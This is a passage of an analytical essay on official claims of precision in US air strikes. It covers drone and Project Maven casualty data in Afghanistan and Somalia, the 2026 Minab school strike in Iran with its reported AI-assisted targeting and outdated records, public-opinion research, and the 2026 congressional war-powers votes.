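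Officials had led the public to expect the opposite of Lewis's result. A year earlier, Brennan had argued that drones distinguished better than other weapons between terrorists and innocent people. But Lewis did not compare the weapons under identical conditions. Commanders may have sent drones after individuals in villages and jets to help soldiers under fire in open country. Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013) adds that the period followed new measures to reduce civilian deaths from air operations, and the crews of manned aircraft may have adapted to these better than drone crews. Because the data are classified, outsiders can't check how much these differences affected the result.

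Even so, a tenfold gap against drones is strong evidence against assuming that a drone's camera and small warhead make it safer. How a force trains its crews and chooses its targets can matter more than both.

### Maven in Somalia

The nearest equivalent for AI is Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which Airwars and The Intercept published together in November 2026. It compares Airwars' records for the two years before and the two years after Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia, which the journalist Katrina Manson dates to December 2017. The last row of the table is based on the figures as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026).

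| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for roughly 19. That higher toll is uncertain because a few strikes can cause many of the deaths. With so few incidents, the rise from one strike in seven to one in five could easily be due to chance.

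The United States had also started to strike more often before Maven arrived. In March 2017 Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which lifted a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the previous year's number. Maven was absent from Somalia for most of Trump's first year.

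The looser rules probably changed the targets as well as the number of strikes, since commanders could now attack people and places they would previously have left alone. If so, deaths per strike might have risen even without the software. The "before" period also mixes the old and new rules, because its last eight or nine months fell under the new ones. Comparing those months with the ones just after December 2017 would be more informative, although there might be too few strikes for a clear answer.

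The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven. If Maven contributed to only a tenth of the 153 strikes, it could hardly have raised or lowered the totals. It is also unclear how well Maven worked. According to Manson's book, the first models detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, but they may have done better in Somalia because their developers had trained them on footage from there.

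The records themselves may have changed. In February 2020, Airwars' minimum for all US actions in Somalia since 2007 was 71 civilian deaths, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). The new analysis has at least 104 for four of those years. Airwars has evidently added or revised incidents since. If journalists and human rights groups paid more attention to Somalia as the strikes multiplied, they would have found a larger share of the deaths. (Africa Command, which at the time of the 2020 report accepted only two, had an even lower starting point.)

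Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and accepts that a firm conclusion about AI's role is "nigh impossible". The article's title is true, but readers may infer from it a cause that the analysis can't establish. The figures do weaken the official case somewhat. If Maven had halved the deaths per strike, other changes would have had to multiply them by about 2.6 to produce the recorded rise. That is possible, but showing it would require data on individual strikes, which only the Pentagon has. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" protects civilians in war, but offered no figures.

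### Why mistaken beliefs last

Corrections often come long after the original claims. The El Burr strike was officially acknowledged as a mistake after a year, and its third victim was acknowledged about six years after that. In the same report on 2025, the Department of War accepted eight civilian deaths in an operation in Iraq in January 2018. Maven's part in the Barisha strike became public only in 2026, so nobody who judged that raid at the time could have counted it for or against AI. By the time a correction comes, many people will have stopped following the story, and those who approved of the strike have little reason to revisit it.

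Some delay is unavoidable, because investigators could not safely visit the sites in Yemen and witnesses in a war zone can be frightened or mistaken. But secrecy also makes official denials easy. A government that releases a total without listing the incidents is hard to prove wrong, and one that calls a report "not credible" doesn't have to show what did happen. Readers who see an official figure and a monitor's figure may choose the one from the source they already trusted.

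For *Seeing Is Disbelieving* (2021), Daniel Silverman, Karl Kaltenthaler and Munqith Dagher combined a survey of Iraqis with records of where the coalition had bombed the Islamic State. Iraqis with more exposure to the strikes were less likely to believe false claims about them. Silverman and colleagues argue that people close to the fighting have better information and a stronger motive to get the facts right, because their safety may depend on it. People farther away rely more on their existing loyalties and the media they use.

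Because the study matched a survey with strike data and was not a randomised experiment, Iraqis who lived near the bombing may have differed from others in ways the researchers could not measure. The false claims also tended to make the coalition look worse, whereas a false belief in precision makes an attacker look better. But the explanation applies at least as well to voters in the attacking country, who live thousands of miles from the strikes, rarely meet a witness and lose nothing personally by being wrong.

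People can respond when they are told that a count of civilian deaths is in doubt, as Kreps's experiment on drone strikes showed. But Kreps told her respondents about the doubt directly, while newspaper readers have to come across it themselves and then decide whether Airwars or a general is more likely to be right.

### Fewer people to check

In 2022, after the *New York Times* investigations, the Pentagon adopted a plan to prevent civilian deaths and investigate them better. The plan included training, a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and a single database for reports of harm. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives and partly completed the other four. Reasons for the slow progress included trouble hiring qualified staff and a committee that took two years to decide which office was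 responsible for what.

In February 2025 officials proposed closing or sharply reducing the centre. Hegseth announced no decision, but the Army stopped funding the database, which had been on schedule to open that October, and staff left or moved to other jobs. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. The centre was also developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents, including the strike on the school in Minab.

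Early in 2025, Hegseth asked his senior commanders whether to cut 65 per cent of the programme's staff, keep only a small central office, or abolish the programme. The Advocate, carrying a ProPublica investigation, says that every commander rejected abolition and that nine chose the 65 per cent cut, which preserved the most of the programme. Commanders have practical reasons to want such staff. According to the inspector general's report, they warned that misidentified targets waste munitions and can prolong a war.

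The inspector general concluded that the department might no longer be able to comply with its civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have, and asked for a plan to fix this. The Pentagon's policy chief disagreed that a plan was necessary. According to Airwars, Hegseth told Congress the same month, May 2026, that no other country does more to limit civilian casualties. He may be right, since the United States is one of very few countries that publish civilian casualty reports.

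On the day the inspector general's findings came out, the US commander leading the war in Iran said his forces had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the abandoned database could have been used for this. By late August the Pentagon was considering whether to restore part of the programme, according to WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026).

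## The Iran war of 2026 and the Minab school strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on the morning of 28 February 2026, and missiles hit the school in Minab within two hours. Hegseth made his best-known claims about precision two days later. In Walsh's experiment, people read the promise of precision before they learned of the deaths, but Americans heard the claims of precision and the news of the dead children at almost the same time, along with their president's claim that Iran was responsible.

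### What officials promised

Hegseth called the campaign "the most-lethal, most-complex and most-precise aerial operation in history" at a briefing on 2 March, according to the Department of War transcript *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. He added that US forces were hitting Iran "surgically, overwhelmingly and unapologetically". He gave no error rate or count of civilian deaths in his opening remarks to support the comparison with earlier wars.

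When Hegseth praised the campaign's precision a second time, he listed its weapons, "B-2s, fighters, drones, missiles", and then promised "No stupid rules of engagement". Rules of engagement are a force's orders about whom it may attack and in what circumstances, and they are one of the main ways a military makes sure it has identified a target correctly. Hegseth was therefore claiming accuracy for the weapons while promising fewer restraints on the choice of targets. He may have meant to remove only restraints that go beyond the law of war. On 8 March he told *60 Minutes* that, unlike Iran, "we never target civilians", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

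General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke after Hegseth. Neither man mentioned AI in his opening remarks, so anyone who concluded that AI had made the strikes precise must have got the idea elsewhere. Neither mentioned the school, although Iranian state media had reported about 150 deaths there the day before. Hegseth warned that the war would bring casualties and honoured the four Americans who had died so far. He spoke of civilians only as victims of Iranian missiles. The public heard a frank warning about soldiers' deaths, but nothing about harm to Iranians beyond the description of the strikes as "precise".

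### A thousand targets in a day

Caine said the attack had struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. An Airwars analysis cited by AP (2026) found that the attack hit more sites in its opening days than recent US or Israeli campaigns, including the one in Gaza, had hit in theirs.

Even when a bombardment is fast, planners may have chosen its targets slowly. Caine described months and sometimes years of planning "against this particular target set". But the longer a target list takes to prepare, the more of its entries will be out of date by the time anyone uses them.

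Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Maven included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

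The reports do not establish that AI chose everything the United States hit, though readers could easily conclude this because that figure is so close to Caine's. Some of the suggestions may have repeated targets already on the military's lists, and officials may have rejected others. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Testing the critics' argument would require knowing how many of the thousand targets the United States would have left alone without the software, and no official has published that number.

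### The strike on the school

Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9.40 a.m. on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. At 10.15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. Staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab telephoned parents and asked them to collect their children. The provincial governor said the strike came at about 10.45, while an injured teacher put it at about 11.16. Many of the bereaved parents said they had half an hour's notice or less.

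The teacher told reporters a second missile followed less than a minute after the first. A Red Crescent doctor said it hit the prayer room, where staff had taken pupils to shelter. Airwars (2026), which collected these accounts, records at least two missiles, and some reports describe three.

Early evidence about the weapon suggested that the United States was responsible. Just Security notes that video showed a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next to the school on the same day, and that experts thought the fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to use that missile. Caine had said on 2 March that the Navy opened its attack with Tomahawks and struck along Iran's southern flank.

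The death toll took longer to establish. The counts below come from Iranian state media and the Minab County prosecutor, both as recorded by Airwars, and from The Philadelphia Inquirer and UN News (2026). The September figure comes from a UN fact-finding mission, as reported in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

| Source | Date in 2026 | Deaths |
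|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | Early March | 168 |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | 11 March | At least 175 |
| Chair of the UN mission | March | More than 168 |
| Minab prosecutor | 9 April | 156, including a fetus |
| UN mission | September | 157, including 123 children |
| Airwars | October | At least 157, including 123 children |

Iranian state media's figure of 168 was about 8 per cent higher than the prosecutor's later count of 156. Airwars, which does not accept a government's list of victims without independent sources, raised its minimum from 152 to 157 and now has a name for every person in that minimum. The early descriptions of the victims were less accurate than the totals. The mission's chair said in March that the great majority were girls, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils. The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls above them.

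The main claim in these reports was true, and the independent count came within one death of the Iranian prosecutor's. But Americans who distrusted Iran had some reason to doubt the reports. AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) reported that the agency's journalists could not reach the site because foreign media need the Iranian authorities' approval. Iran's government also used the deaths in its own campaign. Its footballers arrived at the World Cup wearing "#168" pins, and Amnesty International accused the authorities of exploiting the families' suffering for propaganda.

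### From blaming Iran to "correlated"

Trump blamed Iran at first. He offered no evidence and later suggested that Iran might have its own Tomahawks, according to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the anti-war site Antiwar.com. Hegseth said only that the Pentagon was investigating. A US official told AP that the military knew at once that it had attacked the area but needed time to verify that it had hit a school.

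On 11 March the *New York Times* reported that a military inquiry had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible for the strike and had used outdated targeting data. The next day, Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that relying on such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. So for at least 11 days, a supporter of the war could believe the president's version without dismissing any reported finding by the US military.

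The official position changed little after that. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a House committee that the attack on the school "correlated" with a US strike. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made". Late that month he said, "I don't think it was us". He told reporters he had not read the Pentagon's report.

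The Pentagon was quicker to account for an August 2021 strike in Kabul, in which a Hellfire missile killed ten civilians. It accepted responsibility and explained what had happened in less than a month. Minab was a much larger failure, and the president, who was still calling the campaign a success, had more to lose by admitting it. His opponents complained about the delay, and so did Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, who told AP that Congress had not received enough information.

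The military's own analysis was also delayed, according to a July CNN report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Analysts normally assess a strike in three phases. They completed the first two within a week, and the results supported reports that the missile was American. The third is a full intelligence review, usually by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Nobody had ordered it by early July, although a general from outside Central Command had delivered the findings of a separate investigation in April.

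CNN's sources gave two explanations. One said the DIA could not work on the case during the outside investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a third-phase DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme and the agency's director lost his job. The first explanation plausibly accounts for the wait until April, but it accounts less well for the next three months. The restrictions may also have hurt military operations. According to the same report, Central Command allowed only a few officers to see the interviews with those involved while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran.

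### Old records and missed warnings

Most of what is known about the causes comes from anonymous officials describing this unpublished inquiry. The *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, CNN and Bloomberg each published accounts, and many other outlets repeated them. An explanation that appears in a dozen places may therefore come from only three or four sets of sources, all describing the same inquiry. If those sources agree, they probably describe its findings correctly, but the findings could still be incomplete.

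The accounts agree most about the outdated record in the DIA's database, which still coded the school building as part of a Revolutionary Guard base. The *New York Times* suggests that nobody had updated it because Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the agency, which was more concerned with Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

The official who spoke to AP said that a US government analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that this information never reached the people who prepared targets. According to The Decoder's summary, the *Los Angeles Times* likewise reported that an analyst's note was missed and that computer systems did not share information. A better algorithm for recognising buildings would not have fixed this failure of communication.

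Newer satellite images could also have exposed the mistake. Semafor reported that they showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that a fair amount of public information placed a school at the site. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites an Amnesty International analysis that dates the dividing wall to between 2013 and 2016. But someone who looked at a single recent image with the old label beside it would have had little reason to doubt the label, because the change was obvious only when old and new images were compared. Software can make that comparison quickly, but military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for one.

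In CNN's most serious allegation, three sources said that senior officers had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence before using it, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Officials told CNN that the officers did so for "expediency" and that this led directly to the strike. If the officials are right, the military knew that some of its targets might no longer match their database entries, though it did not know that this particular building was a school.

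Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the attack, and linked their absence to the Pentagon's staff cuts. A former Pentagon official also made that link in comments to AP. Wes Bryant, who had worked at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, said the cuts also stopped the center's work on the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected places, which staff already knew were out of date. A full staff might not have caught the error, because they would have had to look closely at this building among more than a thousand other targets, or to have added it to the list beforehand.

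### Maven's recommendation and human approval

People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven contributed to the error, according to EconoTimes. They said the system recommended a first-day attack on a site that military records still labelled as a Guard facility, and that some Central Command staff then trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time needed to compile a list of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

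Semafor's sources in March had blamed people rather than AI, and both accounts could be true. People created the record and failed to correct it, the software passed it on, and other people accepted the result. It is harder to tell whether Maven changed the outcome. Automation bias may explain why staff accepted the entry, but they might have trusted it just as much on a printed list from the DIA, in which case the problem was their faith in the database. Comparing how often staff rejected targets suggested by Maven with how often they rejected those suggested by analysts could help separate the two explanations, but the Pentagon has published no such comparison.

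David Petraeus, the retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Nobody quoted in these reports claims that Maven ordered the attack. But human approval was a weak safeguard if the person approving the target saw the same mistaken record that the software used.

An invented example shows how much this depends on separate checks. Suppose that a list of 1,000 proposed targets contains ten out-of-date entries, and that three reviewers, each using different evidence, would each catch 70 per cent of such errors. On average, only 0.27 of the ten would get past all three reviewers, while three would get past a single reviewer. But if all three reviewers checked each building against the database that contained the errors, they would approve all ten, however carefully they worked.

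A single disaster can't show whether Hegseth's boast was true. A target list with one mistake in a thousand would be 99.9 per cent correct, and that one mistake could kill 157 people. The campaign might have been more precise than earlier ones and still have hit the school. Officials never published the number of mistaken targets, so the public couldn't tell whether Minab was the only one.

### A mistake or recklessness

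On 17 September the UN mission concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had carried out the strike and had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. This standard is lower than the proof a criminal court would require. EconoTimes names a different offence, directing an attack at a civilian object, but Anzalone and Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) quote passages that refer to an indiscriminate attack.

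Anzalone writes that the mission found the United States had "intentionally targeted" the school. The mission found that the attackers had aimed at that building, and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. But it did not find that the attackers knew children were inside. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, that this went "beyond mere negligence", and that the attackers had acted with "recklessness". The weapon's accuracy made the finding worse for the United States, because it ruled out the excuse of a stray missile.

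The mission asked American officials for information and a meeting, but received no reply. Its report relied on civil society organisations to explain why the United States had mistaken the school for a military site, and they thought outdated intelligence was the most likely reason. The report therefore supports the press accounts of the old record, but it is much weaker evidence about Maven or about decisions inside Central Command.

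The mission also blamed the United States for a second attack that day, on a sports hall in Lamerd, which killed 22 people, five of them children. Central Command denies carrying it out.

Whether the strike was a mistake or reckless could affect public support as well as legal responsibility. In Roblin's experiments, support was lower when civilian deaths were foreseeable than when they were accidental. Trump's remark that "mistakes are made" implied that the Minab deaths were accidental. CNN's report of ignored warnings and the mission's finding of recklessness made the deaths look foreseeable, but they appeared more than four months and more than six months after the strike, respectively, when far fewer people were probably paying attention.

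### Changes at Central Command

By late September the military had responded to the failure partly with more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a short article that draws partly on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command also uses more public information about civilian activity near its targets and has tightened its procedures for reviewing planned targets.

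These changes are well suited to the reported errors. A program that compared the DIA's label with the school's new walls and its presence in public sources should have flagged the Minab target as doubtful. But Maven still can't correct the military's main intelligence databases, so a bad entry that an analyst catches before one strike may still be there when the next is planned. A warning also has to reach someone with the time and authority to act on it, and CNN's sources say that commanders had ignored warnings from people.

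Central Command has not published figures on how many errors the new version catches. The changes may still reassure the public, since "the software now checks for this" is a simple and hopeful explanation. If voters accept it, a failure of precision could strengthen their belief in the technology.

### Measuring the effect on opinion

The critics' argument implies that Hegseth's claims raised support for the war at its start, and Walsh's implies that the deaths in Minab then lowered it by more than they would have without those claims. Surveys on military AI from around that time don't test either prediction. Gallup's poll on AI weapons was taken nearly a year too early, and Jungherr and colleagues finished their fieldwork on the day of Hegseth's briefing. Morning Consult's poll of 6–8 March came before the *New York Times* reported the inquiry's preliminary finding, and it was taken only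 once, so it can't show a change. People can also want human judgment in decisions about lethal force without opposing the war.

Even if pollsters had asked the same question about the war every week, it would still be hard to separate the effect of the Minab strike from the effects of other events. Suppose support fell from 44 to 38 per cent during March. American troops were also dying that month, the Strait of Hormuz was becoming a battlefield, and people were finding out whether the war would be short. Any of these could explain the fall. Support could also have stayed level because Minab reduced it while something else, such as news of military success, raised it.

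A comparison group would help. Suppose a pollster interviewed the same people twice, and half of them had heard about the school strike by the second interview.

| Invented figures for support | Early March | Late March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard about the school | 42% | 33% | −9 |
| Had not heard | 46% | 43% | −3 |

If support would otherwise have changed equally in both groups, hearing about the school reduced it by 6 points among those who heard. They were half of the sample, so this would account for 3 points of the overall 6-point fall. But support might well have changed differently in the two groups anyway. People who had heard about Minab probably followed the news more closely, so they would also have heard more about American deaths. Opponents of the war may have been more likely to notice and remember the story. Some of those who had heard would have believed that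 Iran did it, so the pollster would have to ask whom they blamed and report the answers by party.

Researchers could also use a survey conducted from 9 to 13 March to compare people interviewed just before the *New York Times* story with those interviewed just after it. Little else would have had time to change, although people who answer a pollster's first call tend to differ from those who answer the fourth. This method would measure only the immediate reaction to one report, whereas the public learned about Minab in stages, from the first Iranian claims in February to Bloomberg's reporting in the autumn.

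None of these designs would show whether the promise of precision made the reaction worse. People who believed Hegseth were probably more supportive of the war to begin with, so their support had more room to drop. A survey experiment could avoid this problem by giving every respondent the same account of the school strike but first showing Hegseth's claim to a randomly chosen half. If that half ended up less supportive than the rest, the promise would have lowered their support. The researchers could also vary the explanation for the strike, with some respondents reading about an old database, some about too much trust in Maven and some about officers who ignored warnings.

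## How opinion reaches leaders and legislatures

If claims of precision raised American support for the Iran war, that support could have affected people in Iran only by changing what leaders did. Trump ordered the first strikes without asking Congress, so the public had no formal say in the decision. But presidents usually consider how voters will react before they act, and Congress can try to stop a war once it has begun.

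### How support lowers political risk

A leader who attacks another country may lose the next election, or lose votes in the legislature long before that. The leader has to decide before either happens, so the decision depends on the reaction he or she expects. Suppose a president expects to gain 10 points of political benefit from a strike and to lose 50 if it leads to a massacre of civilians. The strike makes political sense if the chance of a massacre is below 20 per cent. An adviser who convinces the president that new software has cut that chance from 30 to 10 per cent changes the decision, even if no voter ever hears about the software.

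If voters, too, believe the targeting is precise, the president can also expect more approval at the start. The backlash Walsh predicted matters less to a president who faces an election soon or who can keep the findings secret for a while.

Even brief public support for force may be enough to expand what leaders can do later. In an essay on the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, Maxey (2025) argues that public feeling at the start of both wars made it easier to use force and expand executive power. The support faded, but the institutional changes had lasting consequences. For example, Congress authorised force within a week of the 11 September 2001 attacks, and presidents of both parties later cited that authorisation to justify drone strikes in countries few voters had in mind in 2001.

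### Whether politicians follow the polls

In *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020) asked members of the Israeli parliament to consider a crisis and randomly varied what they read about public opinion. The members were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and they thought that defying the public would hurt them politically. Voters' views on security can also affect who wins office. When the researchers asked voters in Israel and the United States to choose between parties or candidates, security policy influenced their choices about as much as economic policy did.

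Allison and colleagues cite other experiments with similar results. Chu and Recchia found that seeing polling data changed senior politicians' views on international issues. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist and former US Air Force officer, found that public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force. Officers don't stand for election, but they may feel a duty to respect the public's wishes, or may fear that the failure of an unpopular operation would harm the military.

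These experiments are good evidence that public support can affect leaders' decisions. They probably overstate how much it does, because the researchers gave each participant a clear account of what the public wanted, while a real leader can often find a poll that favors the policy he prefers. They also don't show whether support based on a belief in precision affects decisions more or less than other support does.

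Senior officers also influence public opinion. *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes* (CNAS, 2013) describes a 2012 survey experiment with 5,500 Americans in which opposition from senior officers lowered support for using force abroad by 7 percentage points and their endorsement raised it by 3. Generals who trust their targeting software could therefore help create the public approval that politicians later see in polls.

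### Officers' decisions about drones

In his dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) tested whether drones make officers more willing to attack. He asked 78 staff and students at two US Air Force colleges whether they would advise attacking a hostile state's chemical weapons plant. The plan used special forces, piloted bombers or drones, depending on the version. Every version gave a moderate chance of success and a 50 per cent chance that the enemy would attack the American force. He asked 303 members of the public much the same question.

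| Force in the plan | Officers who would launch | Public who would launch |
|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | 8% | 61% |
| Piloted bombers | 31% | 52% |
| Drones | 63% | 57% |

The officers were free to reject the attack, so their answers are directly relevant to the threshold for using force. With about 26 officers in each group, the 32-point gap between bombers and drones has a margin of error of roughly 25 points either way. Drones probably made officers more willing to approve the attack, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The differences among the public could easily be due to chance.

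Lin-Greenberg suspected that it was unrealistic to ask civilians to decide whether to launch an attack, so he asked another 1,609 how much they approved of the plan. When success was likely, 77 per cent approved of using drones, 61 per cent of piloted aircraft and 53 per cent of ground forces. When success was unlikely, the figures were 40, 20 and 16 per cent. Using a drone instead of a piloted aircraft raised approval by 16 to 20 points, and a high chance of success raised it by about twice as much.

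A third of the officers who read about drones cited the low risk to American forces to explain their answer. No officer in the other groups gave that reason, and most of those who read about ground forces thought the plan too risky or too unlikely to work. Lin-Greenberg sorted the explanations into six categories, none of which was precision or harm to civilians, so an explanation that mentioned either would have been counted under another category. The experiment provides strong evidence that officers care about the safety of their own side, but little evidence about precision.

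He also ran wargames in which seven teams, totaling 28 people with military experience, planned a reconnaissance flight near a hostile border. They could send a crewed aircraft or a drone with similar sensors. Six teams sent only the drone and the seventh sent both, and all seven wanted to reduce the risk to American lives. The wargames don't show that drones lead to more missions, because the teams had orders to plan one either way.

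*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) reports that when the enemy shot down an American aircraft in a later round, none of the four teams that lost a drone recommended striking back, whereas all three teams that lost a crewed aircraft did. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team agreed. A survey of 158 officers also found milder responses to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. So drones may make it easier both to start using force and to avoid escalation, although another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggested that rivals might be more tempted to shoot them down.

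Software that selects targets for piloted jets does not protect their crews, so it would not have either of these effects. It might still affect officers and the public by convincing them that an attack will succeed. Lin-Greenberg's second survey suggests that this confidence could matter more than the choice of aircraft.

### War powers and the Libya argument

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 is Congress's main attempt to make presidents seek its consent. A president who sends forces into hostilities without authorisation must notify Congress within 48 hours and stop after 60 days unless Congress approves, with up to 30 more days for a safe withdrawal. Under section 5(c), Congress can also order a withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass without the president's signature. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling on a similar device left it doubtful that such an order is binding.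 A joint resolution would bind the president, but he can veto it, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto. A president can therefore continue a war that most of Congress opposes as long as 34 senators vote to uphold his veto.

The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities". American aircraft began attacking the Libyan government's forces on 19 March 2011, and US drones and jets were still carrying out strikes in a NATO campaign when the law's 60-day limit on unauthorised hostilities ran out on 20 May. Congress had not authorised the strikes. In June the Obama administration argued that these operations no longer amounted to hostilities, so the limit did not apply.

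Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this view before a Senate committee by citing four limits. The mission was limited because the United States mostly supported its allies under a United Nations mandate. The exposure of American forces was limited because there were no ground troops, American casualties or serious exchanges of fire. The risk of escalation was low. The military means were modest because American forces were dropping a tiny fraction of the munitions they had used in the Kosovo war of 1999.

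Koh's point about exposure depends entirely on low risk to Americans, and his point about escalation depends partly on it. His argument about military means comes closest to being about precision, because he mentioned Predator drones attacking "discrete targets", but he was measuring how much force the United States used, not how often it hit the wrong people. If the same small number of missiles had repeatedly struck the wrong houses, all four limits would still have held.

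Some officials, including the Pentagon's top lawyer, disagreed with the argument. On 24 June the House voted 295 to 123 against authorising the campaign, then 238 to 180 against restricting its funding. The campaign continued until October. The safety of American crews had helped the president act without consent rather than obtain it.

The Trump administration made a similar argument in late 2025 for its attacks on alleged drug boats. An official described the strikes as precise, but the administration argued that they fell outside the law because drones carried out most of them, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans.

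### The 2026 votes on Iran

When the 60-day deadline for Iran arrived on 1 May, Trump relied on a ceasefire to declare that military action had "terminated". PolitiFact called this argument novel and noted that hostilities had continued periodically. Senate Democrats led by Adam Schiff asked him to release the legal opinion behind it, according to Capitol Releases (2026).

Congress voted repeatedly on resolutions to limit the Iran war. In the first Senate vote, only one senator from each party voted against their party (JURIST's *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran* (2026)). Little had changed by late March, when the Senate rejected a third resolution (Washington Examiner's *Senate Republicans defeat third Democratic attempt at Iran war powers resolution* (2026)). By mid-April the war was hurting Trump's approval ratings as fuel prices rose, according to Bloomberg Government's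 *US House Again Rejects Democratic Attempt to Limit Iran War* (2026). In May the margins were narrowing in both chambers (Arab News' *US House narrowly rejects bid to rein in Trump Iran war powers*).

Al-Monitor (2026) reported that on 19 May the Senate let an Iran war powers resolution move forward for the first time, after seven failures. In June both chambers passed the same concurrent resolution. Gregory Meeks, a senior House Democrat quoted in The Oakland Post's *House passes Iran war powers resolution* (2026), said that more Republicans were listening to constituents who did not want another war. But the measure was not legally binding, according to Michigan Public's *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war* (2026), and the war went on. In September Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who was not seeking re-election, voted for the first time to end the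 war, according to DeCamp's *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* (2026). That measure still failed, and Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026) reports that another failed in November.

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | For–against limiting or ending the war | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Senate | 47–53 | JURIST |
| 5 March | House | 212–219 | JURIST |
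| 24 March | Senate | 47–53 | Washington Examiner |
| 15 April | Senate | 47–52 | Bloomberg Government |
| 16 April | House | 213–214 | Bloomberg Government |
| 13 May | Senate | 49–50 | Arab News |
| 19 May | Senate | 50–47 (to move a resolution forward) | Al-Monitor |
| 3 June | House | 215–208 (passed) | The Oakland Post |
| 23 June | Senate | 50–48 (passed) | Michigan Public |
| 24 September | Senate | 49–50 | DeCamp |
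| 19 November | Senate | 48–51 | Project Euthyna |

The table leaves out several votes. The House narrowly rejected a resolution on 14 May. On 23 July it approved another, and the Senate blocked a similar measure hours later (Zengerle, 2026, *US House votes to curb Trump's Iran war powers but Senate*). On 15 September the House passed the resolution that failed in November.

The direction of these votes is consistent with public opinion slowly reaching Congress. As the war grew less popular, the House went from a seven-vote defeat in March to a seven-vote victory in June. But a few absences can decide votes this close, and about seven House members changing their minds is a small response to months of bad polls.

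### What the debates were about

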